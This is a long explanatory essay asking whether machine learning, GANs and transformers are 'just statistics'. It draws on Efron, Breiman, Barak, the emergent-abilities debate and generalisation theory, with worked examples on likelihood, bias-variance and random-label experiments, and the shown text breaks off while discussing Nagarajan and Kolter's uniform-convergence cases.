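# Is AI merely statistics? What statistical theory does and does not explain about GANs and transformers

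## What do people mean when they say AI is just statistics?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for computer systems that do things people associate with human thought, such as recognising faces, translating text or playing chess. Statistics is the older discipline of drawing conclusions from data. Most of what people call AI today comes from machine learning, in which a computer fits a flexible formula to many examples instead of following rules written out by programmers. Statisticians have been fitting formulas to data since the early 1800s, so people understandably say that AI is "just statistics".

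Versions of this claim appear as blog post titles, including *Large Language Models are Just Statistics* (2025) and *Machine learning is simply statistics*. Academics defend it too. Fokoué (2025), in *No Intelligence Without Statistics*, calls AI "applied statistics at scale". The claim is wrong if it covers everything people call AI. Bender (2026), a linguist, finds that people apply the term to protein-structure predictors, chess programs, transcription software and much else, without a precise definition. A chess program that searches possible moves using hand-written rules learns nothing from data. The claim is worth debating for machine learning, especially deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers.

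### Fitting a formula to data

A small medical example introduces most of the vocabulary. In *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution*, Efron (2020) looks at 812 very sick newborn babies at an African hospital, 207 of whom died. Doctors had recorded eleven measurements for each baby on arrival. Efron fits a logistic regression, a standard formula that turns these measurements into a probability of death. It multiplies each measurement by its own number, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. The eleven multipliers and the constant are adjustable numbers called the model's *parameters*. The parameter for body weight came out at −0.488, so a heavier baby gets a lower estimated risk.

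A *loss* is a number that measures how badly a prediction turned out. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. For a baby who died, that loss is 0.22 if the model predicted an 80% risk of death and 2.30 if it predicted a 10% risk.

*Training* is the search for parameter values that make the average loss small. With all twelve parameters at zero, the formula gives every baby a 50% risk, and the average loss is 0.69. Changing only the constant, so that every baby's predicted risk equals the overall death rate of 25.5%, lowers the average loss to 0.57. Adjusting the other eleven parameters lowers it further. Training a large network is the same kind of search with far more parameters.

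*Test error* is the share of wrong answers on cases not used in training. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) gives an example from his years as a consultant. The US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to predict whether a chemical compound contained chlorine from its mass spectrum, a cheap laboratory reading that otherwise needed a trained chemist to interpret. Breiman had 30,000 compounds of known structure. He built a predictor on 25,000 of them and tested it on the other 5,000. It was right 95% of the time, a test error of 5%.

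*Generalisation* means performing well on data from outside the training set. The term usually refers to new data of the same kind as the training data, but the kind can change. Efron reports that a rule built on the first year's babies had an estimated error rate of 20% on new cases from that year, and 22% on the second year's babies.

A *neural network* chains many simple formulas together. Feeding the eleven measurements into five small logistic regressions, and their five outputs into a sixth, gives a tiny network with 66 parameters (five times twelve, plus six). Training determines what the five in the middle compute. Real networks are much bigger. When Efron tried deep learning on gene-activity readings from men with and without prostate cancer, the software reported 780,736 parameters, and he had 51 men to train it on. A network with more parameters than training examples is *overparameterised*.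 Efron's network misclassified 7 or 8 of the 51 men in the test set, worse than the two best methods he tried but far better than guessing.

The claim that AI is just statistics is harder to judge for two network designs than for logistic regression. The first is the generative adversarial network (GAN), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A GAN trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into data such as pictures of faces, and the discriminator learns to tell those pictures from real photographs. The trained generator produces new faces but supplies no formula for how probable any given face is, which is hard to reconcile with the view that a statistical model assigns probabilities to data.

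The other is the transformer, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017 and which underlies nearly all of today's large language models. It takes in text split into pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its characteristic step, attention, combines information from different positions in the text. So a language model does supply probabilities, much as a textbook statistical model would. The puzzle is how training a model to predict the next token enables it to write working code.

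### Three claims in one slogan

People who call AI "just statistics" may have any of three things in mind.

The *estimation claim* is that to train a neural network is to fit a statistical model to data. This is a claim about a procedure, so one can check it by comparing how networks are trained with how statisticians estimate parameters.

The *explanation claim* is that classical statistics, meaning the results in textbooks from before deep learning, explains why trained networks work as well as they do. A procedure can be statistical even if statisticians can't explain why it works, so evidence for the estimation claim is not evidence for the explanation claim.

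The *correlation claim* is that a trained network contains only surface correlations from its data, such as which words tend to follow which, and nothing that deserves to be called a method or a model of the world. This is usually what people mean by "just" when they say AI is just statistics. *Do Large Language Models (Really) Need Statistical Foundations?* (Su, 2025) opens with a thought experiment in which an octopus taps an undersea cable and listens to human conversations, with no other knowledge of people or their language. The question is whether it could ever understand what they are talking about, however long it listened. Someone who answers no, and who thinks a language model is in the octopus's position, will find the correlation claim attractive.

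An imaginary case shows how someone can accept one of the three claims and reject the other two without contradiction. An engineer trains a network on 10,000 worked additions of three-digit numbers, out of the 810,000 possible pairs. She looks for the parameters that make the correct answers most probable, which is a textbook method of estimation, so she accepts the estimation claim. With 100,000 parameters, her network could store the 10,000 answers and get every other sum wrong, but it gets nearly all of the remaining 800,000 right. The results in her textbooks apply to models with few parameters and plenty of data, not to hers, so she rejects the explanation claim. She then takes the network apart and finds that one part adds digits while another carries the one. A record of which digits go with which answers would have no part for carrying, so she rejects the correlation claim as well.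 Experiments are needed to determine whether real networks are like hers.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak, for example, grants in *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* that the mathematics and code of deep learning are nearly identical to those of model fitting, but he still thinks that training a large network has more in common with teaching a student a skill. People who use the slogan may not mean all of it either. *Machine learning is simply statistics* argues from shared methods under different names (what deep-learning engineers call a softmax classifier, statisticians call multinomial regression), then concedes that theory now lags behind practice. It therefore asserts the estimation claim but gives up a good part of the explanation claim.

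### Two meanings of "statistics"

Some of the disagreement is about what "statistics" means. On a narrow definition, it is inference about a population from a sample, with a statement of how uncertain the inference is. In an example from Efron's 2001 comment on Breiman, drug A did better than drug B in a sample of 20 patients, and the doctor wants to know whether it would do better in all possible patients. Suppose A did better in 14 of the 20. If the drugs were equally good, a result at least that favourable to A would still come up about 6% of the time. Statistics in the narrow sense characteristically produces figures like this 6%, without which the doctor would know only how the drugs did in those 20 patients.

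On a broad definition, statistics covers all learning from data. *Statistics at a Crossroads* (He, Madigan and colleagues, 2019), a report to the US National Science Foundation on the future of the field, describes statistics as "a discipline of learning from data" and counts deep neural networks among its general-purpose methods. Statisticians were already weighing this definition against a narrower one in the 1990s. O'Connor (2008), in *Statistics vs. Machine Learning, fight!*, quotes a 1997 essay in which the statistician Jerome Friedman gave his colleagues two options. They could keep to probabilistic inference, which they did best, and see their influence shrink, or they could define the field by its problems, meaning anything to do with data, and would then have to accept computing.

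On the broad definition, the estimation claim is almost automatically true, because any system that learns from data counts as doing statistics. The claim therefore tells us very little, since it would be just as true of a learning method not yet invented. On the narrow definition, much of deep learning falls outside statistics. An engineer training a network to draw faces does not want to know the value of any single parameter, let alone its margin of error. Su draws the same line between prediction algorithms and inferential statistics, and argues that language models need more of the inferential kind because their outputs vary from one run to the next and people rely on them for decisions that matter. People who say AI is just statistics tend to have the broad sense in mind. *Large Language Models are Just Statistics*, for example, expressly sets aside hypothesis tests and p-values in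 favour of finding patterns and making predictions.

Broadening the definition of statistics does not support the other two claims. If statistics included every future theory of learning, any eventual explanation of neural networks would count as statistical, but the label itself would explain nothing. The explanation claim therefore has to be about existing theory. For the same reason, Barak deliberately addresses classical statistics rather than present-day statisticians, many of whom study deep learning themselves. The correlation claim is about what a network contains after training, which no definition of an academic field can settle.

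### From a joke glossary to Efron's concession

The argument is older than modern deep learning. In the 1990s the statistician Robert Tibshirani wrote a tongue-in-cheek glossary, which O'Connor reproduces, that matches machine-learning terms with their statistical equivalents. "Weights" are parameters, "learning" is fitting, "generalization" is test set performance, and "supervised learning" is regression or classification. The glossary also lists a large grant as $1,000,000 in machine learning and $50,000 in statistics, and a nice place to hold a meeting as Snowbird, Utah, or the French Alps in machine learning and Las Vegas in August in statistics.

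The joke works because the translations are mostly fair, and they are evidence for the estimation claim. But they are incomplete. O'Connor pointed to methods that classify data by geometry alone, without probability theory, and to staples of statistics, such as significance testing, that machine learning mostly ignores. A year later he added that he believed much less of his own post, and that statistics was "the real deal" with bad marketing. The translations also don't explain why an operation works, even when they show that both fields perform it.

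Leo Breiman, a Berkeley statistician who had spent thirteen years as a consultant, turned the joke into a serious dispute. His 2001 essay divides the users of statistical models into two cultures. Both picture nature as a black box, with measurements going in and outcomes coming out. The data-modelling culture assumes a particular formula for the inside of the box, estimates its parameters and draws scientific conclusions from them. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to this group. The algorithmic culture treats the inside of the box as unknown, looks for any function that predicts the outcomes, and judges it by its accuracy on new cases. He put the other 2% of statisticians in this group, along with many people in other fields.

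Breiman complained that most statisticians drew conclusions about their model's mechanism rather than nature's, and seldom checked how well the two matched. He proposed aiming for accuracy first and trying to understand afterwards. He favoured the random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, each grown with some randomness. In a test on recognising letters, a single tree had an error rate of 12.4% and a forest 3.4%. He gave forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. He also acknowledged that no theory for samples of realistic size explained why boosting, another way of combining many weak predictors, worked so well.

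Efron, one of the statisticians who replied in the same issue, began by saying that the essay looked like an argument for "black boxes with lots of knobs to twiddle". His objection was partly technical. Classical theory mostly covers estimates that are unbiased, or nearly so, meaning that they are right on average, and it needs many more data points than parameters. A method with more parameters than data points can succeed only if it favours some answers over others, and statisticians had very little theory about estimates biased in this way. Efron warned that without theory researchers would follow fashion, since a new method always looks better when its inventors tune it more carefully than the old one. He also thought prediction was rarely enough. A post office only needs a program that reads addresses correctly, but most statistical surveys are done to find causes.

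Breiman answered that science generally moves from simple models to complex ones. Physicists use Einstein's equations for cosmology even though Newton's are easier to read. He argued that the better a model predicts, the more one can trust what it identifies as important. This is a reasonable reply on the question of causes, but it mostly doesn't address Efron's complaint about missing theory.

Nineteen years later, Efron conceded that Breiman had been "more prescient than me", because pure prediction algorithms had taken over much as Breiman said they would. Mentch and Hooker (2021), in *Bridging Breiman's Brook*, think "Breiman won" is too simple a verdict, because later work on random forests also exposed the limits of putting prediction first. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2020), the last of whom wrote the glossary, replied to Efron in *Discussion of "Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution"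 by Bradley Efron* that they see more of a continuum between the old methods and the new.

Efron's concession was narrower than it sounds. He accepted that neural networks resemble familiar statistical methods, describing them as "essentially elaborate logistic regression programs". He did not dispute the results either. A random forest misclassified just one of 51 men in his prostate cancer test, though he would still have hesitated to recommend it to a worried friend because the patterns it relied on might not last. He found several explanations of how methods with far more predictors than data points avoid fitting the noise, but none was fully convincing. He compared the situation with statistics before the 1920s, when people routinely made estimates but R. A. Fisher had not yet worked out what made one estimate better than another.

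## How much of AI is statistical estimation?

Training minimises the *cross-entropy* for most classifiers, and for language models while they learn to predict text. This is the best evidence for the claim that AI is statistical estimation, because minimising cross-entropy selects the same parameters as maximum likelihood, the estimation method R. A. Fisher set out in 1922.

### Cross-entropy and likelihood

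The *likelihood* is the probability a model gives to the observed data, viewed as a function of the model's parameters. Maximum likelihood picks the parameter values that make this probability as high as possible. Efron's regression on newborn babies gives each baby a probability of death, p, so the probability of the actual outcome is p for a baby who died and 1 − p for one who survived. If the outcomes are independent, the likelihood is the product of these probabilities over all 812 babies.

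Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. It doesn't move the maximum, because a bigger number always has a bigger logarithm. A minus sign then turns the maximum into a minimum:

−log(likelihood) = sum over all babies of −log(probability given to that baby's outcome)

Each term on the right is the loss on one baby, so dividing the sum by 812 gives the average loss that training minimises. Suppose there were only two babies. The model predicted an 80% risk of death for one, who died, and a 10% risk for the other, who survived. The likelihood is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The two losses are 0.22 and 0.11, and their sum, 0.33, is −log 0.72.

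Cross-entropy, a term from information theory, compares a target distribution q with a predicted distribution p by the formula −Σ q(v) log p(v), summed over every possible outcome v. When the target is an observed outcome, q is 1 for that outcome and 0 for the rest, so the sum reduces to −log p(v) for the observed v.

A language model works the same way, with words as outcomes (strictly, tokens). The probability of a text is the probability of its first word, times the probability of the second word given the first, and so on. Take the training text "the cat sat", and suppose the model gives these probabilities:

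| Words so far | Next word | Probability | Loss (−log) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | the | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| the | cat | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| the cat | sat | 0.25 | 1.39 |

The likelihood of the text is 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.005. The losses add up to 5.30, which is −log 0.005. If training raises the probability of "sat" to 0.5, the likelihood doubles to 0.01 and the total loss falls to 4.61. Any change that lowers the loss raises the likelihood.

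In a large collection of text, the same opening appears many times with different words after it. Suppose "the cat" is followed by "sat" six times in ten, "ran" three times and "slept" once. A model's average loss on those ten cases is lowest when it gives the three words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The loss is then 0.90, compared with 1.10 if it gives each word a probability of one third. So a model can lower its training loss by estimating how often each word comes next.

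A table of counts could predict what comes next after a short opening, but it soon becomes too large as openings get longer. *A Brief Tour of Deep Learning from a Statistical Perspective* (Nalisnick, Smyth and Tran, 2023) gives the example of predicting the next character in a set of statisticians' papers, which contain 96 different characters. A table with a row for every possible run of four characters would need about 85 million rows, while the papers are only about 150,000 characters long. A neural network uses the same parameters for all contexts, so it can make a sensible prediction for a run that wasn't in its training data.

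Other losses have statistical equivalents. Minimising squared error is maximum likelihood for data with normally distributed noise. Weight decay, a common way to keep a network's parameters small, is what statisticians call a ridge penalty.

The equivalence doesn't cover all of training, however. Once a language model can predict text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model writes whole answers, a person or a program scores them, and training raises the average score, which is not the likelihood of any observed data.

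### A regression on learned features

The *generalised linear model*, which John Nelder and Robert Wedderburn introduced in 1972, extends ordinary regression to outcomes such as yes-or-no answers and counts. Like logistic regression, it passes a weighted sum of the inputs, w·x, through a fixed curve g⁻¹:

expected outcome = g⁻¹(w·x)

Logistic regression is the case where g⁻¹ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A deep network keeps this formula for its last step but replaces the raw inputs with features that it computes in earlier layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's output by a table of weights W and applies a simple nonlinear function σ:

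h₁ = σ(W₁x), h₂ = σ(W₂h₁), and so on, up to: expected outcome = g⁻¹(w·h)

where h is the output of the last of these layers. Without the intermediate layers, this is a generalised linear model again. Fokoué therefore describes a deep network as a deep, hierarchical generalised linear model, and the description is accurate.

Intermediate layers make a model much more accurate. On MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, Nalisnick and colleagues report that a generalised linear model classifies about 92% of the test images correctly. Its weights, drawn as pictures, look like blurry templates of the ten digits. An ordinary feedforward network classifies about 99% correctly, and a convolutional network, which detects the same small patterns anywhere in the image, about 99.7%. The first layer of a network trained on these images detects edges rather than whole digits. Nalisnick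 and colleagues think this ability to learn features is "arguably the single most important characteristic" behind the success of neural networks.

All these models can learn from the same images by maximum likelihood, so maximum likelihood can't explain the gap between 92% and 99.7%. The network can represent many more functions, which is a possible explanation, but in textbook theory this flexibility also increases the risk of overfitting.

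The network's parameters also mean less than a regression's. In the 66-parameter network described earlier, one can arrange the five middle logistic regressions in any of 120 orders, moving their weights with them, without changing any prediction. The data therefore don't determine one correct set of weights, whereas Efron could read his −0.488 as the effect of a baby's weight on its estimated risk. Deep learning is statistical estimation of the probabilities that a network outputs, but hardly ever of parameters that anyone wants to know.

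### A training method from 1951

In 1951, Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro published a method for finding where a function equals zero when every measurement of it contains random error. Training has the same problem, because the slope of the average loss with respect to each parameter is zero at the minimum, but computing that slope exactly requires going through the whole data set.

Efron's data on babies illustrate where the random error comes from. Suppose the model has only a constant and gives every baby a 25.5% risk of death, the maximum-likelihood estimate. For one baby, the slope of the loss with respect to the constant is the predicted risk minus the outcome, counting death as 1 and survival as 0. A baby who died has a slope of −0.745, so learning from that baby alone would raise the constant. A survivor has a slope of 0.255, which would lower it. Over all 207 deaths and 605 survivors,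 the slopes cancel. The slope for a randomly chosen baby is therefore right on average, but almost never exactly right.

Robbins and Monro's answer was to take the step anyway and make the steps gradually smaller. The step sizes must add up to infinity, so that the search can get as far as it needs to, but their squares must have a finite sum, so that the errors die out. *Stochastic gradient descent*, the standard way to train neural networks, applies this idea to a small random batch of examples at a time:

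new parameters = old parameters − step size × average slope of the loss over the batch

Nalisnick and colleagues trained a network with batches of 1, 10 and 100 examples. The network improved faster per example seen with the two smaller batch sizes, but reached roughly the same final likelihood with all three.

The method clearly comes from statistics, but its original guarantee does not fully carry over to deep networks. Robbins and Monro assumed a function that crosses zero at only one point, whereas the slope of a deep network's loss can be zero at many points, some of them poor solutions. In 1994 the statisticians Bing Cheng and Michael Titterington expected the weaknesses of this kind of training to limit what neural networks could do. They were wrong, and in 2023 Nalisnick and colleagues still described the reason for the training's success as an open research question.

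### What Fokoué's nine pillars support

Fokoué makes the broadest case for the estimation claim, arguing that the theoretical and methodological core of AI "is, and has always been, statistical". He divides that core into nine pillars: inference, density estimation, sequential learning, generalisation, representation learning, interpretability, causality, optimisation and unification.

Many of the connections he draws are exact. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. If it has no nonlinear functions and minimises squared error, it finds the same compressed space as principal component analysis, which Karl Pearson introduced in 1901. A model that predicts a token from earlier tokens has the same form as the autoregressive models statisticians use to forecast time series.

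"Always" is too strong, though, because AI's early methods included logical reasoning and planning, according to the report by He and colleagues on the future of statistics. The report also traces backpropagation, the procedure for computing all the slopes in a network, to optimal control and signal processing as well as statistics. Like Fokoué, however, it describes the principles of machine learning by the 1990s as close to those of statistics, "if not identical". Some of the nine pillars also describe what statistics could offer AI more than what AI already does. On causality, for example, Fokoué himself says that current machine learning works mainly with associations.

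The pillars don't explain why deep learning succeeds. The 92% model and the 99.7% model both use likelihood and stochastic gradient descent, so these can't account for the gap between the models. Fokoué offers one explanation, a theorem that an infinitely wide network trained by gradient descent behaves like kernel regression, an established statistical method. But the internal features of such a network stay essentially fixed during training, and Nalisnick and colleagues credit the success of real networks to learned features. Fokoué also argues that networks with built-in measures of uncertainty would detect images deliberately altered to cause errors. He reports no experiment, and even a successful one would show that statistics can improve neural networks without showing that it explains their success.

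### Barak's student

In *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics*, Barak compares training a network to teaching a student. A statistician fitting a classical model chooses a function that matches the data, perhaps with a penalty for complexity, and hopes it does well on new data. A student who works through mathematics exercises, by contrast, acquires a skill that also helps with different problems.

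His main example is a network that learns features from unlabelled images, after which a simple linear classifier learns to attach labels to those features. The second stage is ordinary regression, and he says the "magic" happens in the first. He and Nalisnick and colleagues therefore both locate the puzzle in feature learning, though they approach it from opposite directions.

Barak's contrasts are with textbook statistics, so if they hold, they count against the explanation claim but not the estimation claim. He compares statisticians who now study deep learning to twentieth-century physicists, who had to go beyond classical physics. He also calls the comparison with a student "hardly perfect".

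In textbook statistics, mixed data from two sources are harder to learn from than data from either alone. But a student who practises algebra as well as calculus gets no worse at calculus, and Barak says that neural networks likewise benefit from variety.

Later evidence suggests that this depends on the size of the network. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) reset part of a language model with half a billion parameters to random values, then retrained it on a mixture of news and multiple-choice exam questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture, using different random values each time. When exam questions made up 5% of the data, most copies scored close to zero because they failed to answer in the required format. At 10%, the copies split into one group near zero and another at or above 25%, the score for guessing. Above 20%, all scored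 around the guessing level or better. For a model three times as large, a smaller share of exam questions was enough. Different kinds of data may therefore compete for a small network's limited capacity. But a larger share of exam questions also meant more of them, so some copies may have been trained on too few.

Barak also says that performance depends surprisingly little on the loss function or data. A language model can learn by predicting the next token or by filling in blanks. In one of his image experiments, he joined the early layers of a network trained without labels to the later layers of one trained with labels, and the combination worked almost as well as the original networks.

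In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. Models that reached the same loss got about the same scores on 12 tests, regardless of size. This only partly fits the idea that there are many routes to the same skill, because all the models had the same loss function and drew on the same collection of text. The paper also mentions a case that goes against Barak's expectation that raw resources would matter more than the choice of data. LLaMA, with 13 billion parameters, outscored GPT-3, with 175 billion, on a broad exam called MMLU, despite using less computing power. Du and colleagues attribute this to more training text and better filtering.

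Barak's point about *difficulty* has more support, but it separates deep learning from statistics less well. In simple textbook settings, most data points are about equally hard to classify. Barak cites evidence that some images are hard for nearly every network, much as some exercises are hard for nearly every student. Du and colleagues found something similar for whole tests. Scores on RACE, which asks questions about a passage, improved from the start of training, while scores on MMLU, which has a similar multiple-choice format, stayed at the guessing level for a long time. They suggest that MMLU is harder, though they did not test this separately.

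Barak acknowledges that a classical model of mixed data could also produce easy and hard examples. The Rasch model, a statistical model of exam results dating from 1960, is an even closer match. In it, the chance of a correct answer rises with a student's ability and falls with a question's difficulty, and Barak describes networks and images in almost the same way.

### Sudden gains in ability

The most disputed contrast is about sudden gains. In textbook estimation, halving the error typically takes four times as much data, so progress slows down. But students sometimes grasp a concept suddenly. Barak thought language models did something similar and cited jumps in the test scores of Google's PaLM, while noting that the plots showed only three model sizes.

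*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and argues that such abilities therefore can't be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that other researchers use the word for any ability that a model was not explicitly trained to have. Barak's contrast depends on the first sense, in which abilities jump as models get larger.

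Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring method often creates the apparent jump in a model's ability. Suppose a model gets each token of a five-token answer right with probability p, independently of the others, and only fully correct answers count. Its expected score is then p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, that score rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, so steady improvement on each token looks like a sudden breakthrough.

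Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Accuracy jumped with model size, but when they scored the same answers by the number of wrong tokens, the improvement was smooth. They also used more test questions and found that even the small models, which had seemed to score zero, were sometimes right. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, more than 92% of the abilities that researchers had labelled emergent appeared under two scoring rules, both of them all-or-nothing. That share could be high because many of the tests use those rules, so the rescored arithmetic is better evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues said that some emergent abilities might still be real.

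Barak accepted much of this in *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post on the blog Windows on Theory. He wrote that an athlete's jump may get steadily higher with training while the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. But he did not think that made the hurdle an illusion. A long argument or calculation often fails if any step is wrong, and before a model can do the task, people may not know which steps to measure. Even someone who knew a future model's loss precisely might not be able to predict what it could do.

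On that view, sudden gains matter even though something underneath them may be smooth. Later experiments cast doubt on the underlying smoothness, at least for some tasks. Du and colleagues found that scores on MMLU and three other tests stayed at the guessing level until the training loss fell to about 2.2. They rescored two of these tests, including MMLU, using the probability given to the correct answer, which is not an all-or-nothing measure, and found the same threshold. Scores climbed gradually after the threshold, so this is a bend in the curve more than a jump. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also objects that performance on some tasks, including modular arithmetic, remains discontinuous after a change of metric.

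Zhao and colleagues found a reason both sides could be partly right. They trained small transformers to add numbers, starting from hundreds of random initial settings, and tested them on longer numbers than any in training. At many model sizes, the models fell into two groups, those that had learned to handle longer numbers and those that had not. The groups remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error. The proportion of models that succeeded rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained only one model at each size could therefore see a sudden jump even though the odds of success had changed only slightly.

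Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the moment of change within a single training run. They used language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters and ten random starting points for each size. One task was to continue a repeated string. The probability of the correct next token stayed very low for much of training, then jumped between one saved version of the model and the next, mostly 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation assumes that this per-token probability improves smoothly with model size, whereas this experiment found that it did not improve smoothly over training time on this task. The larger models usually made the jump earlier, and all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes made it.

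The jump came when the models learned where to direct their attention. Baherwani and colleagues copied the patterns of 16 attention heads, the units that carry out attention, from the version saved just after the jump into the one saved just before it, and this recovered most of the improvement. In a separate artificial task, where they knew the right pattern in advance, they nudged a new model's attention towards it from the start. The long plateaus disappeared, and the model learned the task almost at once.

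## Why do networks that could memorise their data still generalise?

Maximum likelihood favours whichever model fits the training data best, and a large network can often fit them perfectly. Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman warn in their textbook that a model with no training error "is overfit to the training data and will typically generalize poorly". Yet many image classifiers label every training picture correctly and still do well on new ones. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, quotes the warning but argues that statisticians had the tools to explain such exceptions decades ago. Whether he is right depends on which part of the older theory one considers.

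### Bias and variance

Suppose a researcher could draw many training sets from the same source and fit the same kind of model to each. For any one input, the fitted models would give somewhat different predictions. *Bias* is the gap between their average and the truth, and *variance* measures how widely they scatter around that average. For squared error,

expected error = bias² + variance + noise

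where the noise is the part of the outcome that no model could predict. In this made-up example the true value is 10, and the researcher has four training sets:

| Kind of model | Four predictions | Bias² | Variance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid | 7, 7, 8, 8 | 6.25 | 0.25 | 6.5 |
| Intermediate | 8, 9, 9, 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Flexible | 5, 9, 11, 15 | 0 | 13 | 13 |

The flexible model is right on average but changes a lot from one training set to the next. If added flexibility always lowered bias and raised variance like this, a pattern called the *bias-variance trade-off*, test error would follow a U-shaped curve, with the best model at some intermediate level of flexibility.

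The bias-variance formula is an identity, so no experiment on neural networks could contradict it, but the U-shaped error curve is only a tendency. Averaging many flexible models, as Breiman's random forests do, lowers the variance without adding bias, so Wilson calls "trade-off" a misnomer.

### Bounds based on the size of a class

A *generalisation bound* is a proved upper limit on the error a model will make on new data from the same source as its training data. The simplest one is for a finite list H of candidate functions, drawn up before anyone looks at the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function on the list satisfies

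true error ≤ training error + √((log |H| + log(1/δ)) / 2n)

where |H| is the number of functions, n is the number of training examples and the true error is the expected error rate on new data. With 1,000 functions, 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.01. A function with 5% training error therefore has a true error of at most 6%, unless the sample was one of the unlucky 5%. The term log |H| is there because a longer list is more likely to include a function that fits the sample by luck.

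*Uniform convergence* means that training error is close to true error for all the functions at once. A researcher can then pick the function that best fits the data and still trust its training error.

Most classes contain infinitely many functions, so theorists need another measure of size. The *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest number of points d that the class can label in all 2^d possible ways. A straight line in the plane can split three points in all eight ways if they don't lie in a row, but it can't split any four points in all sixteen, so its VC dimension is 3. The gap between true and training error is then at most about √(d log n / n), up to a constant. VC dimension often rises with the number of parameters, but the curves sin(αx), an example given in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026),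 have one parameter and an infinite VC dimension.

*Rademacher complexity* measures how well a class can fit noise. One attaches a random label σᵢ, either +1 or −1, to each training input xᵢ, finds the function h in the class that matches those labels best, and averages over many random labellings:

Rademacher complexity = average of [ maximum over h of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

Suppose a class contains just two functions, one that always answers +1 and one that always answers −1. With two inputs, one of the functions scores 1 when the two random labels agree, which happens half the time, and both score 0 otherwise, so the complexity is 0.5. With 100 inputs it drops to about 0.08. A class that can produce any labelling has a complexity of 1 however many inputs there are. Since the bound on the gap is roughly twice the complexity, the bound for such a class is about 2, or 200%. This is a *vacuous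 bound*, meaning that it rules nothing out, because no error rate can exceed 100%.

### Training on random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether real networks belong to such a class. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour photographs for training, in ten categories such as frogs and trucks. They replaced every training label with a random one, then trained standard networks on the result. There was nothing left to learn, so they expected training to fail or at least slow down badly. It did neither:

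| Network | Parameters | True labels: correct on test images | Random labels: correct on training images | Random labels: correct on test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1.6 million | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet | 1.4 million | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Plain network, one hidden layer | 1.2 million | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

All three networks had also fitted the true labels perfectly. Zhang and colleagues did not have to change the training settings for the random labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer. The networks even fitted images made of random pixels. On ImageNet, with nearly 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network learned 95.2% of the random labels and got 0.11% of the test images right, about the same as guessing.

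The random-label network has a training error of zero and a true error of about 90%. A bound that covers every function in the class, whatever the labels, must allow for this gap of 90 percentage points. The network trained on true labels has a gap of only 14 points, but the same bound applies to it because the bound depends on the class and not on the labels. Rademacher complexity is near 1 in both cases. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network needs only 2n + d weights to fit any labelling of n points with d coordinates each. For 50,000 of their cropped images, that is about 102,000 weights, a sixteenth as many as Inception had.

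One classical explanation is that practitioners restrain large models with *regularisation*, such as a penalty on large weights. When Zhang and colleagues removed both random cropping and the weight penalty, Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 89.1% to 85.8%. On ImageNet, removing regularisation cut accuracy from 77.8% to 59.8%, so it can matter a lot. But 59.8% is still far above guessing, and they concluded that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for a small gap between training and test accuracy.

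Another defence is that gradient descent might reach only a small part of what a network can represent. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the random labels count against this too, because the same training method found functions that fit pure noise.

These results are consistent with the old theorems, which guarantee a small gap for every possible source of data if the class is small enough. The guarantee doesn't cover a large class, but a model from one can still do well on a particular source. The experiment therefore counts against class size as an explanation of why these networks generalise. Explaining why they generalise is a large part of what the explanation claim would need.

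### When even the tightest uniform bound fails

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, constructed cases where uniform convergence fails even when the bound covers only the functions that training picks from. Restricting the bound this way might otherwise have made it small, because training may pick from a much smaller set of functions when the photographs have their true labels.

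Their simplest case is a linear classifier that takes a weighted sum of the input's coordinates and predicts +1 or −1 according to its sign. A few coordinates carry the signal that determines the label. Another D coordinates are random noise, where D is much larger than the number of training examples, m. After one pass of gradient descent from zero, the weights on the noise coordinates equal the sum of every training example's noise multiplied by its label, so the classifier has in effect stored a copy of each example's noise.

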